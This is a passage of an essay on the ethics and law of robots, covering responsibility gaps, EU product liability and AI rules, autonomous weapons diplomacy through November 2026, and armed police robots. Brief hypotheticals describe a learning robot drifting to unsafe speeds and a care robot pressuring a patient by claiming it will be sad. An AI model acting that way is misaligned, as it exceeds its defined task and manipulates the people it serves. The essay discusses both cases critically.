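Matthias supports the second step with the history of programming. An engineer can read and correct the written rules of an old medical expert system. A neural network, a program made of many adjustable connections, has no written rules to read, so she can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning by trial and error while in use, her tests soon go out of date. Its maker also can't remove every error, because the network learns by making them. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

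Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) supplies the missing argument for the fourth step. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. He also considers whether people could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers about its limitations, and blaming them for what a truly autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, as he does when he fires artillery, but it seems unfair to punish him for choices the machine made. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to answer for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons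 would be wrong, because someone must be able to answer for every death in war.

That conclusion doesn't apply directly in the home, where people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. But it would still be troubling if a company could sell a machine that injures children and truthfully say that no one is to blame.

The move from the second step to the third is too quick. The makers of the galloping dog couldn't predict that it would hit this child on this evening. But they rewarded it for saving power, let it change its own gait and set no speed limit, and any competent engineer could foresee that it might start to run. They therefore had plenty of control over the risk, even though they couldn't control the collision itself. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. This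 leaves a smaller gap, limited to cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still learned something nobody could have expected.

### Can people fill the gap?

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2022) draws on a European Commission report about driverless cars that distinguishes five responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to explain the harm in public, nobody to blame, nobody to pay, nobody with a duty to prevent harm, or nobody who makes a habit of taking responsibility.

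Several philosophers reply that responsibility can be shared among people who each had only a little control. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, finds it spread along the military chain of command. Sven Nyholm, whose view Danaher summarises, compares robots to staff, since a manager can be responsible for what people do under her supervision even if she doesn't control each act. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* adds that any gap in responsibility would result from human decisions to trust a particular learning program and to do without practices that assign responsibility. These replies help identify people who contributed to an injury, but they don't establish carelessness when everyone involved took care.

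Someone could also agree in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that in exchange for the prestige of high office, a person would answer for what the machines do, even with no other connection to it. The head of a robotics company might reasonably agree to publicly explain every serious injury and to resign after too many. But consent doesn't make it fair to imprison her for something she couldn't have prevented, so the proposal works better for explanations than for punishment.

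The gap in payment is the easiest to fill. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody was careless. Statistics about how well a machine usually works are what one needs to plan for these payments, although Matthias objects that they don't settle who is responsible when it fails. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 robots and one in 10,000 injures somebody each year, at an average cost of 50,000 euros. Nobody can predict which ten people will be hurt, but the maker can expect to pay 500,000 euros a year and can cover this by adding five euros to the price of each robot for every year it is expected to be in use. These numbers are invented, but insurers make such calculations for cars and boilers all the time.

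Compensation does not give the injured child's parents anyone to resent. According to Danaher's summary, Daniel Tigard thinks this isn't a real gap. If no human is connected closely enough to the harm and a machine can't properly be blamed, then nobody deserves blame and nobody has escaped it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment. If being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, the parents' anger may have no proper target. But if it means owing people an explanation, the maker can give one, provided the robot kept a record of what it did.

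Danaher goes further, arguing that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator, every option leaves some moral wrong. People can pretend the choice isn't tragic, make it themselves and live with the distress, or delegate it. If they delegate it to another person, that person bears the distress, but a machine would feel none. Delegating some tragic choices to machines could therefore spare people suffering, if they accept that no one will be fully responsible for the result.

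He claims only that this is sometimes true, and he admits that some machines would make the burden worse. Even so, his claim applies to few cases. Somebody has to write the rule that a ventilator program follows, and she may agonise over it as the doctor would have. An accident in which a robot runs into a child involves no tragic choice. Most injuries by home robots will probably be of that kind, and nobody has a good reason to welcome a gap in those cases.

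### What European law requires

European lawmakers have mostly taken the artefact view. Three pieces of legislation matter most for robots, and in early December 2026 all of them were in transition. (Ning and Ding describe the United States as more fragmented, with no comprehensive federal law on AI and a patchwork of state rules.)

| Law | What it settles | When it applies to robots |
|---|---|---|
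| Product Liability Directive | Who pays after an injury | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Whether a machine is safe enough to sell | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in products | How makers test, document and supervise the AI | From August 2027 in the original text |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, the term now includes software, and an online platform can be liable for a defective product sold through it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* states that liability without fault applies to all movable things and the software inside them. So the law makes no special category for robots. The supplier of a robot's language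 model also counts as a manufacturer, and neither it nor the robot's manufacturer can avoid liability to an injured person through a contractual disclaimer.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. They can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also make presumptions in the injured person's favour if her account is likely to be true but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex.

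The Machinery Regulation aims to prevent accidents. If a machine's control system changes its own behaviour through learning, the maker must ensure that the machine stays within its defined task and space, and that people can correct it at any time. An independent body must assess learning systems that perform a safety function. The regulation excludes ordinary electrical household appliances that other safety laws already cover, so it won't apply to most robot vacuum cleaners. A humanoid that dusts the shelves and also helps its owner out of bed is harder to classify.

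The AI Act doesn't have a category for robots either. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an independent safety assessment. A program that stops a robot's arm before it hits someone could therefore count as high-risk, while one that makes small talk probably would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI in products until as late as August 2028. Even without the delay, those duties didn't yet apply to a robot sold in December 2026. The Act's ban on AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm has applied since February 2025.

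Technical standards fill in the details. Makers usually don't have to follow them, but following one that the EU has officially recognised gives them a presumption that they have met the corresponding legal requirements. An ISO standard for personal care robots dates from 2014. Walking robots raise a problem that most machines don't have, because cutting the power makes an industrial arm stop but makes a standing humanoid fall over. If a robot of height *h* topples like a stiff pole, the top of its head hits the floor at a speed of

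v = √(3gh)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance actively, but it concerns industrial robots. An emergency stop for a home humanoid should probably make it sit down before the motors lose power.

### A broken hip

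Suppose the elderly woman's medicine robot can walk, and its maker places it on the European market in February 2027. Like the dog in Matthias's example, it learns over several months that moving faster saves power. It then comes round a corner at twice its original speed, knocks her over and breaks her hip.

Her lawyer asks the court to order the maker to hand over the robot's movement records. These show the change in speed, and a patient is entitled to expect that a care robot will not start running indoors. It would not help the maker to argue that the robot learned this after the sale, because its ability to learn is part of what the court has to judge, and the maker went on controlling its software through updates. In many countries the maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Matthias described a very similar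 accident in 2004, so that defence should fail and the maker or its insurer would have to pay.

The result could change with the facts:

| If instead ... | Then probably ... |
|---|---|
| the maker had placed the robot on the market in November 2026 | the 1985 directive applies, and she has a harder time proving the defect |
| faulty software from the model supplier caused the collision | she can claim the full amount from either company, and they settle the rest between them |
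| an update a year after the sale removed a speed limit | the maker is liable for the update |
| she had ignored clear instructions to keep the corridor free | the court may reduce her compensation |
| the robot was standing still in its proper place and she tripped over it | there is no defect, and product law gives her nothing |

Under liability "without fault", the maker pays even if it was careful, but, as the last row shows, only if the product was defective. A patient who falls over a robot that has no defect has to rely on her health insurance, as she would if she tripped over a chair. That seems fair, but Boddington's drinking robot is a harder case. It works as promised, so a patient who falls on the way to the toilet would struggle to show a defect. She would have a better claim against a hospital that had introduced the robot without arranging more help at night.

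Moral responsibility also extends to more parties than legal liability does. Under Miller's rules, the engineers who rewarded the robot for saving power are responsible, and so is the care agency if it never watched the robot move around her flat. Neither is likely to be named in the court's judgment if the maker's insurer settles the claim.

### Where robots strain the model

Robots are stronger than most computing artefacts, but this is a weak reason to put them in a separate category, since cars and lifts also contain computers and can kill. Home robots are new in combining force with a very wide range of tasks. Engineers traditionally make a strong machine safe by keeping people out of the area where it moves, which they can't do in somebody's bedroom. They can instead limit the force for each task, so that an arm capable of lifting a patient is too weak to hurt her when it hands her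 a pill. Releasing software early and fixing it later is tolerable for a web page, but it would be reckless for a robot arm. The same people should therefore be responsible for robots as for other artefacts, but the amount of testing before sale should depend on how badly the machine could injure someone.

Ordinary regulation has more trouble with robots that keep learning after they are sold, because a machine that passes inspection may behave differently a year later. Ning and Ding propose that regulators reassess a robot after a major software update, after a set period such as 12 months, or when users report a significant change in how people relate to it. That is reasonable for a robot that lifts patients but excessive for a vacuum cleaner. A cheaper precaution is to fix the dangerous parameters, such as walking speed and grip strength, and let the robot learn the rest, such as where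 a patient keeps her glasses. The maker may also go bankrupt while its robots are still learning, leaving an injured person with a good claim against a company that cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would solve that, as it does for cars.

Product law is least suited to dealing with lifelike appearance, since a robot that makes people fond of it is often working as its designers intended. Bryson notes that the British Standard BS 8611 lists both deception, intentional or not, and anthropomorphism as hazards. Ning and Ding cite research finding that people became attached to social robots within weeks and that taking the robots away could cause measurable distress. The new directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. But if a company shuts down a companion robot's service, an owner who becomes depressed still has to show that the robot was defective, even though it may have worked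 very well until the shutdown.

Müller thought in 2017 that hardly anyone would mistake a robot for a living thing, given the hardware. This is probably still true, but people can be manipulated by a machine they know to be a machine. Suppose the medicine robot tells the patient it will be sad if she doesn't swallow her pill. She knows it has no feelings, and the pill is good for her, so it is doubtful whether the robot has deceived her or caused the significant harm that the AI Act requires. But it has put pressure on her that a decent nurse would avoid. A short rule against robots expressing feelings to get patients to accept treatment, or to keep customers paying, would deal with this better than a new legal status for robots.

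## Should robots be regulated like weapons?

Weapons law deals mainly with intentional harm, whereas product law deals mainly with accidents. Weapons law limits who may own weapons, which weapons anyone may build, where exporters may send them and how owners may use them. Lawmakers could apply any of these limits to robots without the others.

| Limit on | Example for weapons | What it could mean for robots |
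|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Licences and background checks for gun buyers | A licence to own a strong humanoid |
| Manufacture | Treaties banning chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines | No robots that choose human targets by themselves |
| Export | Government permits for arms sales | A permit to ship a robot dog to certain countries |
| Use | Laws on self-defence, and the laws of war | No use of any robot to injure people |

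### Parcels or a gun

Most robots are dual use, meaning suited to both civilian and military purposes. A four-legged robot needs good balance, cameras and a back that can bear a load, whether it delivers parcels or carries a rifle. Ghost Robotics, an American company, showed a rifle-carrying robot of this kind at a US Army trade show in 2021, and Chinese soldiers brought one to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024.

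Export officials have dealt with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, for decades. About 40 states belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which lists the arms and dual-use goods that need an export licence. The lists rely on technical thresholds. For example, a machine tool needs a licence if it cuts metal more precisely than most factories require. A similar threshold is hard to find for a walking robot, because a rifle weighs only about four kilograms and any robot that can carry shopping can also carry a rifle.

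The European Union also regulates exports by purpose. An exporter may need a licence even for unlisted goods if the buyer wants them for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This approach suits robots better, though buyers can lie about how they will use them.

### The national security exception

The first of the five British principles rules out designing robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. Boden and colleagues accept that a creative user could turn almost any robot to violence, so their rule covers what a robot is designed for and leaves misuse to other laws. It allows the parcel robot but prohibits a robot with a built-in gun unless that robot is made for national security.

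Bryson recalls that most of the group had pacifist leanings. They accepted the exception because they thought the principles would lose their influence if they opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. She also mentions that Britain was the world's sixth-largest arms dealer when she wrote.

Researchers reviewed the principles at a workshop in Sheffield in 2016. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the organisers asked whether the weapons exception made the principles less useful, and that the participants unanimously wanted the principles amended, though not only on this point. One of the organisers was the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He went on to challenge the exception at length in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017). His case against autonomous weapon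 systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, is set out briefly in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* (2018):

- **Morality.** Leaving a machine to decide whom to kill crosses a fundamental line.
- **Distinction.** The laws of war protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and machines can't reliably tell them from fighters.
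- **Proportionality.** Software can help to reduce the damage from an attack, but it can't judge whether the military advantage justifies that damage. The advantage is not a number, and judging it takes an experienced commander.
- **Precaution.** A military target can fill up with civilians, so somebody has to reassess it on the spot.
- **Review.** International law requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Nobody can formally verify the programs of autonomous weapons, and testing leaves too much risk of surprises.
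- **Stability.** Such weapons could start a conflict by accident, and nobody can predict how two sides' swarms would interact. Leaders may also go to war more readily if no soldiers come home dead.

His point about distinction is the most dated. He relied on expert meetings held in 2014 and expected the technology to improve, which it has. But recognising a rifle is much easier than recognising that the man holding it is a farmer guarding his goats. The point about review is too strong for small decision programs, since Dennis's team verified some properties of an unmanned aircraft's decisions, but it is right about the large neural networks that would have to recognise the targets.

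All these arguments concern weapons that choose their own targets. The British exception also covers teleoperated weapons, such as a gun on tracks that a soldier fires from a console, and his arguments barely apply to those. His arguments therefore support narrowing the exception more than deleting it.

### Calo's open robots

An army buys an armed robot to use as a weapon, but a household robot becomes a weapon only if somebody misuses it. In that case, the question is whether its maker should pay for any harm.

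The legal scholar Ryan Calo tried to answer this question by comparing robot makers with computer makers, gun makers and website operators. In *Open Robotics* (2011), he calls a robot closed if it has one job and runs only its maker's software, like most robot vacuum cleaners. An open robot has no fixed job, runs anybody's software and accepts new parts. He expects open robots to speed up innovation, as open personal computers did.

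But computers rarely injured anyone. When a computer crash cost a business money, American courts usually refused compensation for the purely financial loss. A robot can break somebody's arm, and a jury may struggle to tell whether the machine, an app or the owner was at fault. Calo feared that investors would therefore fund only closed robots.

Congress had already helped two industries with a similar problem. In 1996 it protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2005 it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over what people do with guns, because even unsuccessful suits were expensive to fight. Calo proposed that, at least for a time, nobody should be able to sue the maker of an open robot over an injury that results from

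- the use to which the owner put the robot,
- software from someone else that the owner chose to run, or
- the owner's changes to the hardware.

If an owner installed a gardening app and the robot broke a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker. The same would hold if the owner rigged the robot to attack intruders, since the mere possibility of adding a weapon would not be grounds for a lawsuit. An injured person could still sue if the robot was unmodified and running its maker's software, or if careless design was the sole cause of the injury.

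Calo rejected blanket immunity because the fear of lawsuits encourages makers to build safe machines. He would not protect app developers either, since an app usually has a particular purpose and its developer can anticipate how people will use it. He also suggested that owners buy insurance, with premiums based on how much harm the robot could do.

The comparison with guns can support opposite conclusions. In an early sketch of the proposal (Stanford CIS, 2009), Calo wrote that robots should not be treated like guns, whose makers could face liability if the guns were too easy to modify. Two years later, he used gun makers' immunity as one of his models. In the United States, treating robots like guns could mean strict rules for owners and unusually lenient ones for makers.

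The 2005 law bars most suits over the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun that worked as its maker intended. Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the "Makers" Movement* (2016) quotes the view that the law "effectively ended the 'gun tort' era" and recommends similar protection for other technologies. Under ordinary product law, by contrast, a person hurt by a ladder or a car can often sue over a misuse that the maker should have foreseen. The federal commission that oversees the safety of toasters and toys has no authority over guns. Gun makers can still face some claims, such as those over design defects.

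Calo's immunity matters most when the misuse was predictable and easy to prevent. If the maker could not have foreseen the misuse, it would probably win the case even without immunity. But if a maker learns that a popular app switches off the limit on its robot's grip, liability would give it a reason to block the app, and immunity would remove that reason. Calo's insurance proposal avoids this problem because it compensates injured people without excusing anyone from liability.

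The British group had a related worry. Its members strongly supported open-source software, but they asked what happens when "script kiddies", inexperienced hackers who use other people's programs, get hold of robots. They said they needed help with the question.

### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor checks each proposed shot against the laws of war, thinks robots could eventually break those laws less often than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. It doesn't take revenge for a dead friend, and it could record what the humans around it do. Arkin often cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

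The most serious objection is about reliability, because even high accuracy may not be enough. Suppose there are 10 fighters in a crowd of 1,000 people, and a program classifies fighters and civilians correctly 99 percent of the time. It will target about 10 fighters and about 10 of the 990 civilians, so about half of the people it targets will be civilians. Every copy of the program will also have the same flaws, whereas one soldier's bad judgement isn't automatically shared by other soldiers.

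Arkin can reply that armies should use such robots only in narrow missions where few civilians are present, and he has preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban. That is reasonable, but much of his argument supports teleoperated robots just as well, because a soldier at a console isn't in danger and can also wait. The strongest military reason for autonomy is that the enemy can jam the radio link. This explains why armies want autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons would be more lawful.

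Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's war crime has the same weakness as the argument about the galloping robot dog. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town takes a risk she could foresee, and the law can hold her responsible for it.

Others object that it is degrading for a person to die by a machine's decision. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow develops this objection using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people owe even their enemies a certain respect as human beings. He concedes that the strongest form of the argument depends on thinking of the robot itself as the killer. The argument is much weaker if the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, so people who see robots as tools can't easily use its strongest form.

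In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2019) advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. The word has several meanings, and other weapons violate dignity too. Killing someone with an artillery shell, for example, hardly seems more respectful. The arguments that autonomous weapons are unreliable and make wars easier to start are better, because they don't depend on who is doing the killing.

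### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

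The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text in the last hours:

1. On Friday afternoon, they discussed negotiating a "framework protocol", though few people seemed to know what that was.
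2. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about two in the morning, the text said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no decision on whether it would bind anyone.
4. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

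The conference therefore ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The legal news service Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most governments answered that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

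Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant step forward. He told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on clear and immediate negotiations (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the experts now have to draft an instrument and not just elements of one, although in 2028 a single state will still be able to stop it from becoming binding.

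Løvold concludes that states which want rules will have to make them outside the convention. The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and Stop Killer Robots reports that 163 states have supported a resolution there on autonomous weapons. The obvious precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which supporters also concluded outside the convention. Legal trade in those mines almost stopped, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise attract most states but not the main producers.

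### A promise by robot makers

Outside war, companies have set the main limits on arming robots. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and four others pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. They did not object to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

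The pledge is worth having because a robot's maker can refuse a sale, withhold support or write terms that forbid weapons. But it has no penalties and doesn't bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics. Companies also change their minds. In 2026 the head of Skydio, which supplies many American police forces with drones, said the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its products. The digital-rights organisation EFF concludes that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethics than on law.

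### Police robots

In July 2016 a man in Dallas shot and killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police drove a bomb-disposal robot up to him with an explosive on its arm and killed him. Officers controlled the robot remotely throughout, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have made no difference. A ban on manufacturing armed robots would not have helped either, since this one was built for disposing of bombs.

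San Francisco's police asked in 2022 for permission to use deadly force through robots in extreme cases. The city's supervisors agreed, then reversed their vote after a public outcry, as Gizmodo reports. The city became the first to ban its police from using robots this way. Before the vote, EFF had warned of "mission creep", in which police acquire equipment for emergencies and end up using it routinely, and gave the example of military-grade Predator drones flying over protests.

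The British principles would also keep lethal robots out of policing. Bryson argues that police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. The argument fails as stated, because police may also kill to protect other people, as the Dallas police said they were doing. But it points to an important difference, since an officer controlling a robot from a console can't claim to have feared for their own life, as officers who shoot somebody often do.

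The Policing Project also warns that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them, that a weapon could misfire, and that somebody could hack the robot. It argues that having no rules is bad for supporters of armed robots too, because a single disaster could turn the public against all police robots, including those that search collapsed buildings.

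Several American states have considered bills on weaponized robots, which differ mainly in whom they cover. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts three of them.

| State | Who could not arm a robot | Notable details |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Civilians | Critics also wanted limits on police surveillance by robot |
| Massachusetts | Most people | Exceptions for defence contractors and police bomb squads |
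| Montana | Anyone, including local police | The broadest of the three |

According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the state's bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, and to make information about their robots public. The bomb-squad exception makes sense because these squads use small charges or jets of water to destroy suspicious packages. But the Dallas robot was a bomb-squad robot, so the exception should cover only destroying such packages.

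Few laws on armed robots are in force yet. On 30 November 2026, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans were discovering that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. This is slightly too sweeping, since Virginia, for example, has long barred state and local agencies from deploying armed drones, though its ban doesn't cover walking robots.

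EFF wants laws to cover drones and ground robots together, and to forbid tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets as well as deadly force. A ban on lethal robots alone would not cover the drones that a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned to test in schools in Georgia and Florida in the autumn of 2026. These drones would crash into an attacker or shoot irritants at him, but are not supposed to kill. EFF doubts that they would stop a gunman, and warns that he might shoot at the drone and hit the children running away behind it.

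### Banned for other reasons

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, announced the broadest American restriction on robots so far, a ban on new imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. It cited supply-chain, cybersecurity and national-security risks, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The restriction has nothing to do with guns, and the same decision covers foreign-made power inverters. The common concern is that a foreign maker might be able to interfere with these products, or that the country might come to depend on them.

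The ban stops Americans from importing a new Chinese humanoid for housework, but it doesn't stop them from buying a domestic robot dog and mounting a rifle on it. This is consistent, because espionage and sabotage are separate dangers from shooting, but the ban should not count as progress on armed robots. Unitree signed the pledge against weapons, but the Pentagon has since listed it among companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military or aid it. China rejects the listing.

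Calo warned that the United States could fall behind countries where it is harder to sue, and it has fallen behind in humanoid robots. Companies shipped about 15,000 humanoids in 2025. Unitree and AGIBOT, both Chinese, each shipped more than 5,000, while American companies such as Tesla shipped a few hundred each at most. But an analyst quoted by ABC News attributes the Chinese companies' lead to faster growth in production and lower costs. Immunity from lawsuits would not have changed either much.

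### By device, by use or by capability

A law can single out a kind of machine, a kind of action or a dangerous ability.

| Basis | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The import ban | Customs officers can apply it by looking | Covers harmless machines and misses dangerous ones of a different shape |
| Use | San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robot | Applies to any machine | Does little to stop people who don't mind breaking the law |
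| Capability | A ban on weapons that select human targets | Follows the danger | Inspectors must test for it, and an update can change it |

Rules about devices depend on a definition of a robot, and engineers can't agree on one. A 2021 New York bill would have banned police from using armed robots, robots for surveillance, and unarmed robots that could cause injury. It defined a robot as any artificial system that "senses, processes and acts, to at least some degree" (quoted in Tenth Amendment Center, 2022). That definition covers automatic doors and patrol cars with emergency braking, and a patrol car can cause injury. A narrower definition, such as "a robot with legs", would not cover a robot that carried the same gun on wheels.

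Rules about how robots are used avoid this problem. Another proposal from 2021, in New York City, would have prohibited the police from using or threatening to use armed robots, or from using any robot in a way that was substantially likely to cause death or injury. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model. This kind of rule would have covered the Dallas robot, whatever its designers intended. It also permits useful work. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal survey, distinguishes first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing, and the same robot could do all four. A city can forbid the use of force and still let the robot look for survivors after a fire.

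Police forces are a good target for such rules because they have budgets, records and commanders whom a court can question. Murderers will ignore the rules, so limits on capability are more useful against them. Those limits should apply to the parts that turn a robot into a weapon. Civilian uses such as parcel delivery rarely require a gun mount or software that finds people and aims at them. Governments could license those parts as they license guns, and leave legs and cameras to product law. Because software is easy to copy, licensing is more likely to delay determined attackers than to stop them, but it could stop many who are less determined.

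The robot that gives the elderly woman her medicine could hurt her even though it is unarmed. A rule about use would make it assault to have the robot force a pill into her mouth, as it already is for a nurse to do so by hand. A limit on the strength of the robot's grip would make this harder to do. Requiring a licence to own the robot would add very little protection, because the person most likely to misuse it is a relative or carer with no criminal record.
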